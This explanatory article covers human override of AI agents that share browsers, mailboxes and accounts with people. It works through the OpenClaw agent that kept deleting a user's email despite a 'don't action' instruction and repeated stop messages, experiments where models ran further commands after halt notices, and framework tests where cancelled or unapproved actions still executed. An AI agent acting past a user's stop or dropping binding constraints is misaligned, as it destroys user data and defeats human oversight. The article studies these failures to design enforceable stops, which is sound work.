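# Human override of AI agents that share tools, devices or accounts with people

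## Two controllers on one device or account: terms and basic designs

Human override of an AI agent means a person stopping the agent, rejecting a step it proposes, taking over its work, or withdrawing its access. Agents now work in browsers, desktops, code repositories, mailboxes and vehicles that people can operate at the same time, which makes override harder than pressing an off switch. The person and the agent may undo or repeat each other's work, and a Stop button in one window may not stop a program already running elsewhere.

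For example, a user asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there for a total of less than 600 euros. The agent works in a browser window on her laptop, signed in to her airline account, and she can also use her mouse and keyboard in that window. Halfway through, she sees that the agent has chosen the wrong weekend. She presses Stop, corrects the dates herself, and lets the agent continue with the hotel.

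An *agent* here is an AI model with software that lets it act through tools, accounts or devices over many steps. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the word much the same meaning. The *harness* is the software around the model that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and can stop them. A language model on its own only writes text (Joshi 2026, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*), so "click Pay" remains a line of text until the harness carries it out. Definitions of the harness vary slightly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, while the United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also includes the operational configuration. The difference matters little for override, because the model's proposals become actions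 only through the harness. A builder can therefore make a stop binding there, whereas a typed request to stop is more text for the model to interpret.

A *controller* is any person or agent that can currently cause a tool, device or account to act, with or without permission. Before the user presses Stop, the browser has two controllers, the user and the agent. Pressing Stop is an *override*. When she starts correcting the dates in the agent's place, that is a *takeover*, and when she lets the agent continue, that is a *handback*. A *handover* is a transfer of control in either direction. An *in-flight action* is one that had already started when the override arrived. For example, if the agent submitted the payment form a second before she pressed Stop, the airline may still charge her card.

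Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user assumes control of the task environment or of steps in the work. They note that both depend on whether the system aborts actions in progress, lets the current step finish, or rolls something back. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) stepped in when the agent got stuck in a loop, ignored a price limit, or had trouble with an awkward web page. Some took control before any error because they feared one they could not undo. A good design therefore has to serve users who want to fix one field and return the browser to the agent, as well as users who are alarmed.

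### Engagement and disengagement

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, is the nearest thing to an official vocabulary for handovers. Its public abstract lists four areas: observing and changing a system's state, the process and cost of control transfer, reaction to uncertainty during transfer, and verification and validation. The free preview contains the definitions and overview, but the detailed clauses on transfer and its uncertainties are only in the full 34-page text, which ISO sells for 159 Swiss francs.

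Those definitions split a transfer into *engagement*, in which a controller takes over a set of control points, and *disengagement*, in which a controller releases them. Control points are the parts of an interface where someone can apply control. In the booking example, they are the mouse, the keyboard and the harness's own channel into the browser. According to a note, engagement can include a confirmation that control has passed. The introduction includes a warning that uncertainty can exist on both the AI system's side and the external agent's. To be controllable, according to the overview, a system must be able to show its state to the controller and to accept and execute the controller's instructions.

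The ISO/IEC definition of a controller fits shared browsers and mailboxes imperfectly. It defines a controller as an *authorized* human or other external agent, and the thing under control is mainly the AI system itself. In the cases that follow, a person and an agent compete for control of a third thing, and one of them may be able to act on it without authorization. For example, an agent whose login still works after the user withdraws permission would not be a controller under the standard, but it must count as one here because its clicks still take effect.

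### Three ways to share

Under the simplest arrangement, the *single-controller rule*, exactly one party may act at any moment, and each change of control is explicit so that both parties know who has it. Telling the agent to wait is a weak way to apply this rule because it depends on the model's compliance. A *lockout* avoids that dependence by technically blocking the party that is not in control. The block should not end just because a timer runs out or the agent restarts. A *latched override* stays in force until a person deliberately releases it.

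Someone still has to record who has control, and that record can be wrong. Joshi compares two methods for the related problem of allowing only one program to write to a log. A lock file is simple, but a program that crashes may leave its lock behind, and taking over an abandoned lock can cause race conditions. A lease expires automatically but requires a check on every write. Stopping late actions also requires a *fencing token*, a number that increases each time control changes hands. Suppose the agent controlled the browser under number 7 and the user's takeover raised it to 8. A click that the agent sent before the takeover but that arrives afterward still carries 7, so the browser rejects it. The browser or the account has to make this check, because the agent may not yet have been notified that it lost control.

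Taking turns is slow. The agent sits idle while the user types, even if it could have been comparing hotels, and the user waits while the agent finishes or abandons a step. A transfer also needs a person who is present and ready. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have studied this problem for years under the name adjustable autonomy. An agent that decides when to act, ask or transfer control must allow for slow replies and for actions already underway. The paper adds that escalation achieves little if the person lacks context, time or expertise.

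Another arrangement lets both controllers act at once and uses software to detect conflicts. The danger is *stale state*, information that was correct when one controller read it but is now out of date because someone else has changed something. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) gives an example from a colour-matching game. An agent chose the cyan swatch, but the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds it needed to emit the click. A separate watcher program discarded the click before it could hit the orange swatch, and the agent looked again and solved the task. The game moved the swatches here, but a user scrolling the page would have the same effect.

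Detection has drawbacks that taking turns avoids. The system must monitor constantly and intervene before an action takes effect, because it cannot discard a click on Pay once the airline has accepted it. It also catches only the conflicts that appear in the data it compares. For example, the user might move a flight to the following weekend while the agent books a hotel for the original one. The bookings no longer match, but a system that checks only for changes to the same page or clicks that miss their target would not detect the conflict.

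Each party can instead work on a separate copy, session or account and merge the results afterwards. For example, the agent assembles an itinerary in its own browser profile, and the user accepts, edits or discards it. Neither interferes with the other, and bad work is easy to discard. But someone has to reconcile the two versions, and the longer they stay separate, the more there is to reconcile. Many things also can't be copied. Two browser sessions signed in to one airline account still share one set of bookings and one card. In such cases, a harness can hold outgoing actions in a staging area until a person or program has checked them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that this reduced irreversible mistakes in earlier work.

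### What the incoming controller has to know

*State transfer* means telling the incoming controller the current state, the goal and its constraints, which steps are done, which are pending, and who holds control. At the handback in the example, the agent needs to know that the flight form now shows the later weekend, that the 600-euro ceiling still applies, that nobody has paid yet, that the hotel still has to be booked, and that it may act again. Giving the agent the chat so far would not adequately convey any of these items.

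Anthropic's guide uses a flight-booking agent to distinguish the transcript from the outcome. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Shah and Kathrotia distinguish four places where an agent's state is kept: the working context that the model reads, the stored history of the session, the environment (files, pages, applications), and memory that persists between sessions. Removing turns from the context doesn't undo a file write or a request already sent. A user's changes to the environment can also be missing from the transcript, which matters when she hands control back to the agent. If she corrects the dates with her mouse, for example, the transcript won't show the correction unless the harness adds a record of it.

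Nobody may know whether a pending step happened, for example if the connection dropped while the agent was paying for a ticket. Joshi proposes that the harness log each consequential call before running it. If no result survives a crash, the harness would insert a placeholder that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating", because an agent without that warning may well buy a second ticket.

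Constraints can also get lost when a session grows too long for the model and the harness replaces the older part with a summary, as many harnesses do. This step is called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent suggest emails to delete and instructed it not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a scripted message prompted it to continue, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had dropped the instruction. The team built the test after the OpenClaw case, a reported email deletion in which Stop messages also failed to stop the agent. Across their wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of such constraints on average, while a separately maintained list kept over 90%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also reports that summaries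 of real user sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone much more often than they dropped the features to build.

A handoff can mention a constraint without making clear that it is binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied handoffs between agents in synthetic office tasks, where one agent had correctly found that a required approval was missing. Some handoffs described the approval as a formality, and the next agent went ahead. The researchers describe a blocker with four fields: that it stops the action, what must happen first, who can resolve it, and what to do meanwhile. Restoring all four in 64 degraded handoffs, each run twice, cut forbidden actions from 85.2% of runs to zero. When they restored everything except the stop label, 7% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. These handoffs were between models, so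 the figures do not directly apply to a person handing a browser back to an agent, but the four fields would fit easily into a handback note.

A model can still misread good notes. When Wang and colleagues restated the "don't act" instruction after compaction, unauthorized mail deletions still occurred in 13 sessions in 100, down from 30. This is a reason to keep the last item, who holds control, outside the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to store active approvals and its audit log where the agent cannot modify them, and a record of the current controller belongs in the same place.

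### How much happens before a stop takes hold

*Override delay* is the time from the first wrong action until no further action can take effect. A rough estimate of its cost is:

actions after the first error = action rate × (time to notice + time to deliver the order + time to enforce it) + in-flight actions

Suppose an agent performs 20 actions a minute. The user needs 60 seconds to notice an error, the stop order takes 30 seconds to reach the harness, and the harness takes 10 seconds to stop starting new work. In those 100 seconds, the agent completes about 33 actions, plus any still in progress. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, and changing them one at a time shows how much each adds to the total.

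| Case | Delay in seconds | Actions, without those in flight |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 33 |
| User notices after 20 seconds | 60 | 20 |
| Order arrives in 5 seconds | 75 | 25 |
| Harness enforces at once | 90 | 30 |
| Agent performs 1.25 actions a minute | 100 | 2 |

The slow agent in the last row is a desktop agent that *OSWorld-Human* (2025) recorded taking over 40 minutes for 50 steps. A person could catch up with an agent that slow, but probably not with one that takes 20 actions a minute. The faster the agent, the more each second of delay matters.

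Noticing takes the most time in this example, and it may take longer than 60 seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because their generic checks could not have revealed them. Such defects can go unnoticed indefinitely. A forced pause limits the damage without relying on anyone's attention. The paper also cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a human intervened.

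How soon a user's message reaches a running agent depends on how it is sent. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a research agent in which a stop command interrupts running work immediately, while a typed remark waits for the next turn boundary. Some harnesses queue all typed messages until the agent finishes its current turn, so a typed "stop" can arrive after the agent has done the work the user wanted to prevent.

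Enforcement can fail even when the system reports that it succeeded. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of his own harness. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three runs the command kept running and completed its side effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found a similar problem in agent frameworks, where tools running in separate threads kept running after a cancellation.

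The in-flight term can also exceed one. Under the counting rules in *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that clicks a field, types text and presses Enter in a single request has sent one batch but taken three actions. The formula also counts every action equally, however much harm it does. One shell command can delete a whole folder, so with some tools even one action after an error is too many, and only approval beforehand can prevent it.

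### How shared control fails

Six failure modes recur in the cases:

- **Both act:** the new controller has engaged and the old one has not disengaged, so their actions collide.
- **Neither acts:** one party has let go before the other has taken hold.
- **Each believes the other has control:** a handover happened, or failed to happen, without a confirmation that both received.
- **The override lapses:** a timeout, restart or summary removes the stop, though nobody chose to release it.
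- **The agent resumes on stale state:** after handback it continues from what it saw before the person's changes.
- **The override cannot reach the agent:** the order gets lost or waits in a queue, or nothing that receives it can stop the work.

The last of these comes close to what ISO/IEC calls an out of control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for feasible control instructions or cannot execute them. Listening and executing are separate problems. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy built from 695 incidents, classifies 42 as failures of intervention or handoff, in which someone recognized the problem but could not restore human control. In 25 of the 42, the agent received the user's objection but continued or escalated anyway. A faster channel would not have helped in those cases, because the agent could still act after the objection arrived.

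## Stop messages that did not stop an agent: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted email from Summer Yue's inbox while she texted it from her phone to stop. Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people want. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Hers ran on a Mac mini. Her 23 February post on X about the episode had close to 10 million views by early March (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

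### What Yue reported

In replies that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue said the agent had done the same job well for weeks on a small test account, her "toy inbox". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too. She wanted it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

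The best record of what followed is a screenshot Yue posted, which Willison (2026), a programmer, described in detail on his weblog. It shows the agent running shell commands against her Gmail account. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that is not on a keep list. Another comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 PM Yue asked what was going on and what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. She ran to the Mac mini, and the agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes that phrase from her later chat with the agent.

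The agent appears to have removed hundreds of emails from Yue's inbox, some of them only archived, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise count. In the later chat, reproduced in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds. It gave this estimate in an apology, and nobody seems to have checked it against the mailbox. Çıtak (2026) puts the number at over 200, a figure that does not appear in Yue's quoted posts. The entry in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* also gives "hundreds", but the OECD labels the text as AI-generated, so it hardly counts as confirmation. The researcher Kate Crawford told an audience at a trade fair in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the whole inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent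 "attempted to delete" emails, and relies on a single press report.

Most of that mail was probably recoverable. Archived messages stay in a Gmail account, and Gmail normally keeps trashed ones for 30 days, so Yue could have restored them unless the agent had also emptied the trash. Neither Windows Central nor the AI Incident Database mentions whether she restored them.

The explanation for the failure also relies on Yue's account. She wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction when the harness summarized the conversation. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues later reproduced the failure in tests. But Yue was not sure it was the only cause. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's standing instructions, and she told a reader that she might have missed one. The agent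 later said that it remembered her instruction, but this is little evidence for or against her explanation, because she had just repeated the instruction in her question.

### How a chat message reaches a running agent

OpenClaw's gateway is the program that receives messages from all the chat apps and sorts them into sessions, roughly one per conversation. It compares each message with a short list of stop commands. If the message matches, the gateway aborts the run directly, without involving the model. Any other message goes to the model as ordinary text, and if the agent is already working, that text has to be added to the current run.

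The gateway can't simply start a second run to deal with it. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, each session has at most one active run, because two runs could collide over the same session files and logs. So the gateway follows one of four queue modes, which the user can set for all channels, for one channel or for one conversation:

| Mode | When the model receives the message | What happens to the current run |
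|---|---|---|
| Steer | After the current batch of tool calls, before the next model call | It continues, with the message added |
| Followup | In a later turn, after the run ends | It continues unchanged |
| Collect | In a later turn, together with other waiting messages | It continues unchanged |
| Interrupt | In a new run that starts at once | The gateway aborts it |

Steer, the mode whose name most suggests a way to stop the agent, does not abort a tool that is already running. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the model asks for one or more tool calls, and the runtime executes all of them. The runtime then ends the turn and adds any waiting messages to the conversation before calling the model again. If one of those tool calls is a shell loop that trashes mail, the user's "stop" waits until the loop has finished. OpenClaw still states this limit in a later version of the page.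 The September release, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), lets users on some OpenAI connections correct GPT-6 Astra before it has finished a response, but this does not shorten the wait for a running tool.

In interrupt mode, any new message quickly aborts the current run, so Yue's first message at 6:00 would have done so even though it was a question and not a stop order. The agent would then have started a new run in the same conversation to answer her, quite possibly without her original instruction. The override isn't latched, so nothing in this mode would have prevented the new run from resuming the deletions.

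### What OpenClaw did with "stop" in February

The default is now steer, but in February it was very probably collect. *OpenClaw Command Queue*, by Hex, lists collect as the default. That article is marketing for a paid guide and would be weak evidence by itself, but it paraphrases OpenClaw's older documentation and is consistent with the changelog, which shows that steer became the default for active runs in version 2026.4.29, two months after the incident (OpenClaw, 2026).

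If Yue kept the default queue setting, the gateway held her four messages until the run ended, and the model received none of them while it was deleting. According to the agent's own comments, the run would end when the old mail was gone. The usual description of the case, that the agent ignored her, may therefore be wrong. An agent that read "Do not do that" and carried on would look the same in the screenshot as one that never received the message. Which happened depends on her queue setting, which she does not mention in her quoted posts.

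She had a working stop command on her phone. The old code, visible in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, recognized the command /stop and six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The gateway removed surrounding spaces, converted the message to lower case and looked for an exact match. "Stop" alone would have aborted the run. "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match because of its second word, and even "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark. So her three messages went into the queue as ordinary conversation. This assumes that Yue's copy contained the old code. Her version is unknown, but OpenClaw (2026) had released 2026.2.21 only two days before her post, and the wider list of phrases came later than that.

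A successful /stop ends the current run, clears the messages waiting in that session and stops any sub-agents the run has started. The user gets a reply with the number of sub-agents stopped. The current gateway cancels the waiting messages before the active run. If it cancelled the run first, a waiting message could start new work in a session that the user believes she has stopped. In a session with several owners, the gateway cancels only what the requester has authority over, so a colleague who sees the agent going wrong may be unable to stop it.

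### The fix, and what it leaves to the model

OpenClaw's developers responded two days after Yue's post, releasing version 2026.2.24 in the early hours of 25 February (UTC). OpenClaw (2026) lists new stop phrases in the changelog, including "stop openclaw", and stop words in several other languages. The gateway now also ignores trailing punctuation, as in the changelog's example, "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The entry does not name Yue, but it uses her wording. The code change also added "stop don't do anything".

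The tests in the first version of the change required the gateway to treat "Do not do that" as ordinary text, presumably because a user might write the same words about a draft email. By the release, it was also a stop phrase. All three of Yue's orders to stop now trigger an abort, but her opening question does not. The current list of stop phrases, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, now includes "halt" and no longer includes "wait".

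This repairs the case that happened, but other frightened users will type other things. The match is still strict, so OpenClaw treats "stop deleting my mail" as an ordinary message. A looser rule would catch more real stops, but it would also abort runs by mistake, for example when someone writes "stop using bullet points in the summary". The looser rule still seems better for a mailbox, because a mistaken abort only means restarting the run. A stop button that users could reach from their phones would avoid the need to guess whether a message means stop. OpenClaw's web interface already had a stop button in February, but Yue was using a chat app.

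The larger gap is in stopping background processes, which are programs that the agent starts through its shell tool and that keep running on their own. The current help page tells users to end one by asking the agent to run a kill command, so they again have to rely on the model's cooperation even when the model is misbehaving. Nobody has published enough detail to show whether Yue's mail was being deleted by such a process or by a series of short commands. Killing everything on the host works in both cases, which is perhaps why it worked for her.

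### Stop orders that the model reads

When the harness does not execute a stop itself, the model has to notice, understand and act on the stop message. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how often models do that mid-task.

In the experiment, an agent connected to a server and ran a read-only health check of its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. In 40 of the 60 trials, the agent received a notice after its first or second command saying that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. In 20 of these trials, the harness added the notice to the output of the agent's last command. In the other 20, it inserted the same text into the conversation as a message, which is close to what steer does with a user's text. All trials used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini.

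None of the 40 agents stopped. After the halt they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the check. No agent mentioned the halt when it arrived in command output, but all 20 that received it as a message reported it, usually after finishing the job. A better delivery route would not have changed the outcome with these two models.

Both models are now old, and the result does not hold for every model. In a later experiment on the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, even though the notice came in command output, while GPT-4o mini again stopped in none. With so few trials, Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Whether a typed stop works seems to depend heavily on the model, and few users of a chat agent would know whether it works on theirs.

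Munirathinam then moved the decision to stop from the model to a program in the harness, which scanned every tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. The program stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models. Its design guaranteed that result, as the paper acknowledges, but the trials also showed that the models' real tool calls did not break the program and that it never ended the loop in 60 trials without a halt. On the same mock task without the program, the models stopped in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its trials, while the other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in 8 of 100. Across the 120 trials without the program, the six models carried out 195 further actions.

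Timing also mattered. When a login banner told agents before they began work that automated access was prohibited, four commercial models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. Munirathinam's explanation is that a request to stop competes with the drive to finish a task already under way. The results fit that explanation, but the agents also had little reason to stop quickly, because the health check took only about four harmless commands. The paper acknowledges that some agents may have been winding down rather than defying the order. A model might be more willing to stop in Yue's situation, where the agent was deleting her email and its own user was objecting. So the experiment doesn't show that steer would have failed her, only that she couldn't have counted on it.

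### What the delay cost

Yue's timestamps are enough to apply the override-delay estimate roughly. If the deletions began at 6:00, ran at a steady pace and reached 200 emails when she killed the processes at 6:04, the agent would have removed 50 emails a minute. Only the times of her messages come from the screenshot, and the other figures are assumptions.

| First message that aborts the run | Emails gone |
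|---|---|
| The question at 6:00 (interrupt mode) | Almost none |
| "Do not do that" at 6:01 (version 2026.2.24) | 50 |
| "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 | 100 |
| None; she kills the processes at 6:04 | 200 |

On these numbers, the February fix would have saved three-quarters of the mail if aborting the run also ended the command that was deleting it. If the agent had been working for ten minutes before she looked, most of the loss would have occurred before she noticed, and faster stop handling would have saved a much smaller share.

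The network probably did not cause the slow delivery. Her messages most likely reached the Mac mini within seconds and then waited there, though a different queue setting could have delivered them to the agent sooner. Even one action already in progress could have deleted many emails, since one of the agent's searches asked for up to 20 at a time and a shell loop has no such limit.

### The case for a softer stop

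Many messages to a working agent are corrections and should not abort it. OpenClaw's *Steer* gives the example of asking a coding agent to prefer a smaller patch. A user who asks for that would be annoyed to lose the work done so far.

Hex defends collect on similar grounds. In his example, a user writes "deploy this" and then sends three more messages, the last of which says not to publish until he approves. The agent can make better sense of the corrections when it reads them together. But unless all four messages arrive fast enough for OpenClaw to bundle them before it starts a run, "deploy this" starts one by itself, and collect holds the other three until that run ends. The agent then reads the corrections after it has deployed. Collect suits an agent that is writing an answer, but it is a poor choice for one that can delete or publish.

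A hard abort can also cause damage. Suppose an agent is moving a meeting, and the harness kills the run after the agent has cancelled the old invitation but before it has sent the new one. The attendees then have no meeting. A steered agent could send the new invitation and then stop. Munirathinam's halt notice follows a specification under which the agent must stop, though it may first complete the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, and should then report what it did. But the model determines which step is minimal, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went on to complete the whole health check.

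A harness could avoid most of this conflict by blocking new deletions, payments and outgoing messages as soon as the user objects, while still letting the model read and reply to the user. The user could then approve any closing step, such as the new invitation. With such a block at 6:00, Yue would have received an answer to her question and kept her mail. But the harness must identify which actions change something. That is easy when the agent has separate tools for reading and trashing mail. OpenClaw was working through a general shell, where a search and a mass deletion are both commands, and a harness that can't distinguish them has to block both.

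## Pausing, rejecting and cancelling in six agent frameworks

Yue's orders to stop probably waited in a queue while her agent worked. A stop can also arrive on time and still fail if the software halts only part of what is running. Many developers build their harness from an *agent framework*, a library that supplies the loop around the model and ready-made controls for pausing a run, rejecting an action or cancelling. *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, tested these controls in six open-source frameworks and found gaps in all of them.

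Its only author, Sajjad Khan, is an independent researcher in London who also wrote the repair that the paper recommends. That gives him a stake in the problem being serious, so his results deserve a check by someone else. Such a check would be cheap, because the basic tests need no access to a model. He judges the frameworks by four conditions:

- While a run waits for approval, none of its gated actions executes.
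- A rejected action never executes.
- After a resume, each action executes at most once.
- Once the framework has reported a cancellation or a timeout, no further action of that run takes effect.

A *gated* action here is one the operator expects the control to hold back. It counts as executed once the tool can no longer take it back, for instance when a mail server accepts an email. No framework guarantees all four conditions in a specification. Khan derives them from the names of the controls and from documentation, such as LangGraph's description of a feature that pauses "graph execution" until outside input arrives. He leaves it to the maintainers to say whether a gap is a bug or a design choice.

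### Tests without a model

Each of the basic tests, which the paper calls probes, is a small workflow of ordinary functions with no language model in it. In one, a function asks for approval while another writes a line to a log, which represents sending an email. If the line appears before anyone has answered, the framework fails. Khan fixed the pass condition for each probe in advance and got the same verdicts in at least three computing environments. Because no model is involved, a failure must come from the framework, but the probes can't show how often a real agent would run into it.

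| Framework and version | Parallel action runs during the pause | Action repeats on resume | Cancelled action still lands | Action lands after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
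| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes, before the timeout report |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CrewAI collects human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate that an action could bypass. LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the five failures in the first column come from four independent designs.

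### The action that runs while a person decides

Suppose an agent has to release a new version of a web shop and announce it to customers. The developer requires approval for the release but not for the announcement.

- **10:00:00** The model requests both actions in the same turn, and the framework starts both.
- **10:00:00** The release reaches its approval step and waits.
- **10:00:01** The announcement goes out to the customers.
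- **10:00:01** The framework finishes the step and shows the user the approval request.
- **10:00:30** The user rejects the release. The shop stays as it was, but the customers have already read about the new version.

The approval step paused only its own branch of the work. In every failing probe, the parallel action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could have delivered a decision, so the user could not have prevented it by responding faster. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the parallel action ran in all 20 repetitions at each length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

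He then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run during a pause. All 577 actions that LangGraph had scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch.

The 363 show that the action behind the approval does wait, while something else in the same step runs without waiting. Developers are therefore better off attaching an approval to every risky tool than putting a single approval in the workflow and expecting it to pause the whole run. But it isn't always obvious which tools are risky. The announcement, for example, looks harmless and becomes a mistake only if the user rejects the release.

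Khan reports that a LangGraph maintainer has filed an issue about steps with two pending approvals, which run again after the user has answered only one because LangGraph doesn't store which request the answer belongs to. The project lists the issue as an enhancement and has not closed it, though it has merged a partial fix and closed three related bugs in January 2026. The maintainers therefore accept that something is missing, but they don't necessarily accept Khan's four conditions.

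### The action that runs twice

Suppose a step in a LangGraph booking workflow charges a 50-euro deposit and then asks the user whether to confirm the room. When she approves, LangGraph restarts the step from its first line, so it charges the deposit a second time and then uses her answer to confirm the room.

Both versions of LangGraph repeated the action in the probe. The documentation warns that a resumed step starts from the beginning, so a careful developer can avoid this by putting the charge after the question or in a separate, earlier step. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK all keep a record of completed work and did not repeat the action.

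A crash can produce the same result less predictably. In one LangGraph setting, the software saves the record of a finished task and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. Khan reported to the project that a crash between the two saves made the step run again on one machine but not on another. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate, and three proposed code changes would fix the order. Until one is in place, an agent may pass a developer's crash test and still charge somebody twice once deployed.

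### Cancellations and timeouts that come too early

A user cancels a run while a tool is preparing an email. The framework confirms the cancellation, but the email goes out three seconds later. All five Python frameworks behaved this way when the tool ran in a *worker thread*, a separate strand of execution that Python cannot safely kill from outside. Cancelling the run only made the framework stop waiting for the thread, which kept running.

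The result depended on how the tool was written. LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's SDK cancelled cleanly when Khan wrote the same tool as a coroutine, a function that regularly gives control back to the program running it. LangGraph.js failed even then, because JavaScript cannot interrupt this kind of work once it has begun. A user who presses Cancel cannot tell which kind of tool is running. With OpenClaw's queue, Yue could at least see that her agent was still working, whereas here the software reports that the work has stopped.

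Timeouts failed in more varied ways. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan used the surrounding program's deadline function. The program reported a timeout, and the action took effect afterwards. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. OpenAI's SDK raises an error while the agent is being built if the developer sets a time limit on a tool that the SDK can't interrupt. That seems the best of these approaches, since nobody can come to rely on a limit that doesn't work.

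Joshi saw the same problem in a single run of his own harness. The harness reported that a command had timed out after 3 seconds, but the command ran to the end and held up the turn for 45 seconds. A false timeout can be worse than a slow tool, because an agent told that a payment timed out has good reason to pay again.

Khan ran the same probes on Temporal, a well-known workflow engine built to survive crashes. It recorded each completed action and repeated none of them, but the other failures remained. A parallel action ran during the wait for approval, and actions took effect after a cancellation and after a deadline. Temporal could cancel a tool cleanly if the tool regularly reported back to it. These results are consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative and does not promise a pause across parallel branches.

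### How often agents would trigger the leak

The first failure can occur only when a model requests several actions in one turn. Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookups, and gave them to five models 100 times each. GPT-4o requested the consequential action together with a lookup in 14% of the runs in which it used that tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. GPT-4o's rate on its worst task was 75%. Llama 3.3 almost never combined the calls when Khan reached it through one provider, but did so in 8% of usable runs through another.

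The live test used three tasks that had often produced parallel requests and passed the output of four models to a LangGraph workflow. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action executed during the approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek. This happened whenever a model made parallel requests. Results for GPT-4o were similar in LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

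Khan's test workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another. The models themselves requested the consequential action alongside lookups. Judging by the 363 cases above, if he had attached the approval to that action, the lookups would have run and the action would have waited. The 215 runs show that real models produce requests that leak in a workflow arranged like his, but not that an ordinary approval, attached to a dangerous tool, fails in 18% of runs.

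Another of his experiments is closer to the web-shop example. It used five jobs that each require two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people, or merging code and announcing it. GPT-4o requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. He chose the jobs because they require two such actions, so the result applies only to similar jobs, but a business would have plenty of them.

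Models were more cautious on τ-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline customer-service tasks written by other researchers. GPT-4o and Claude mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. Khan examined 431 turns with tool calls, of which 71 contained a consequential action, and none of the 71 combined it with a lookup. GPT-4o requested two changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action, and Claude never did. The benchmark's own solutions require at least two changes in 60 of 165 tasks, so opportunities to combine changes are common. Khan calls the gap latent, which is fair for these models, but GPT-4o is old and a newer model may combine actions more or less often.

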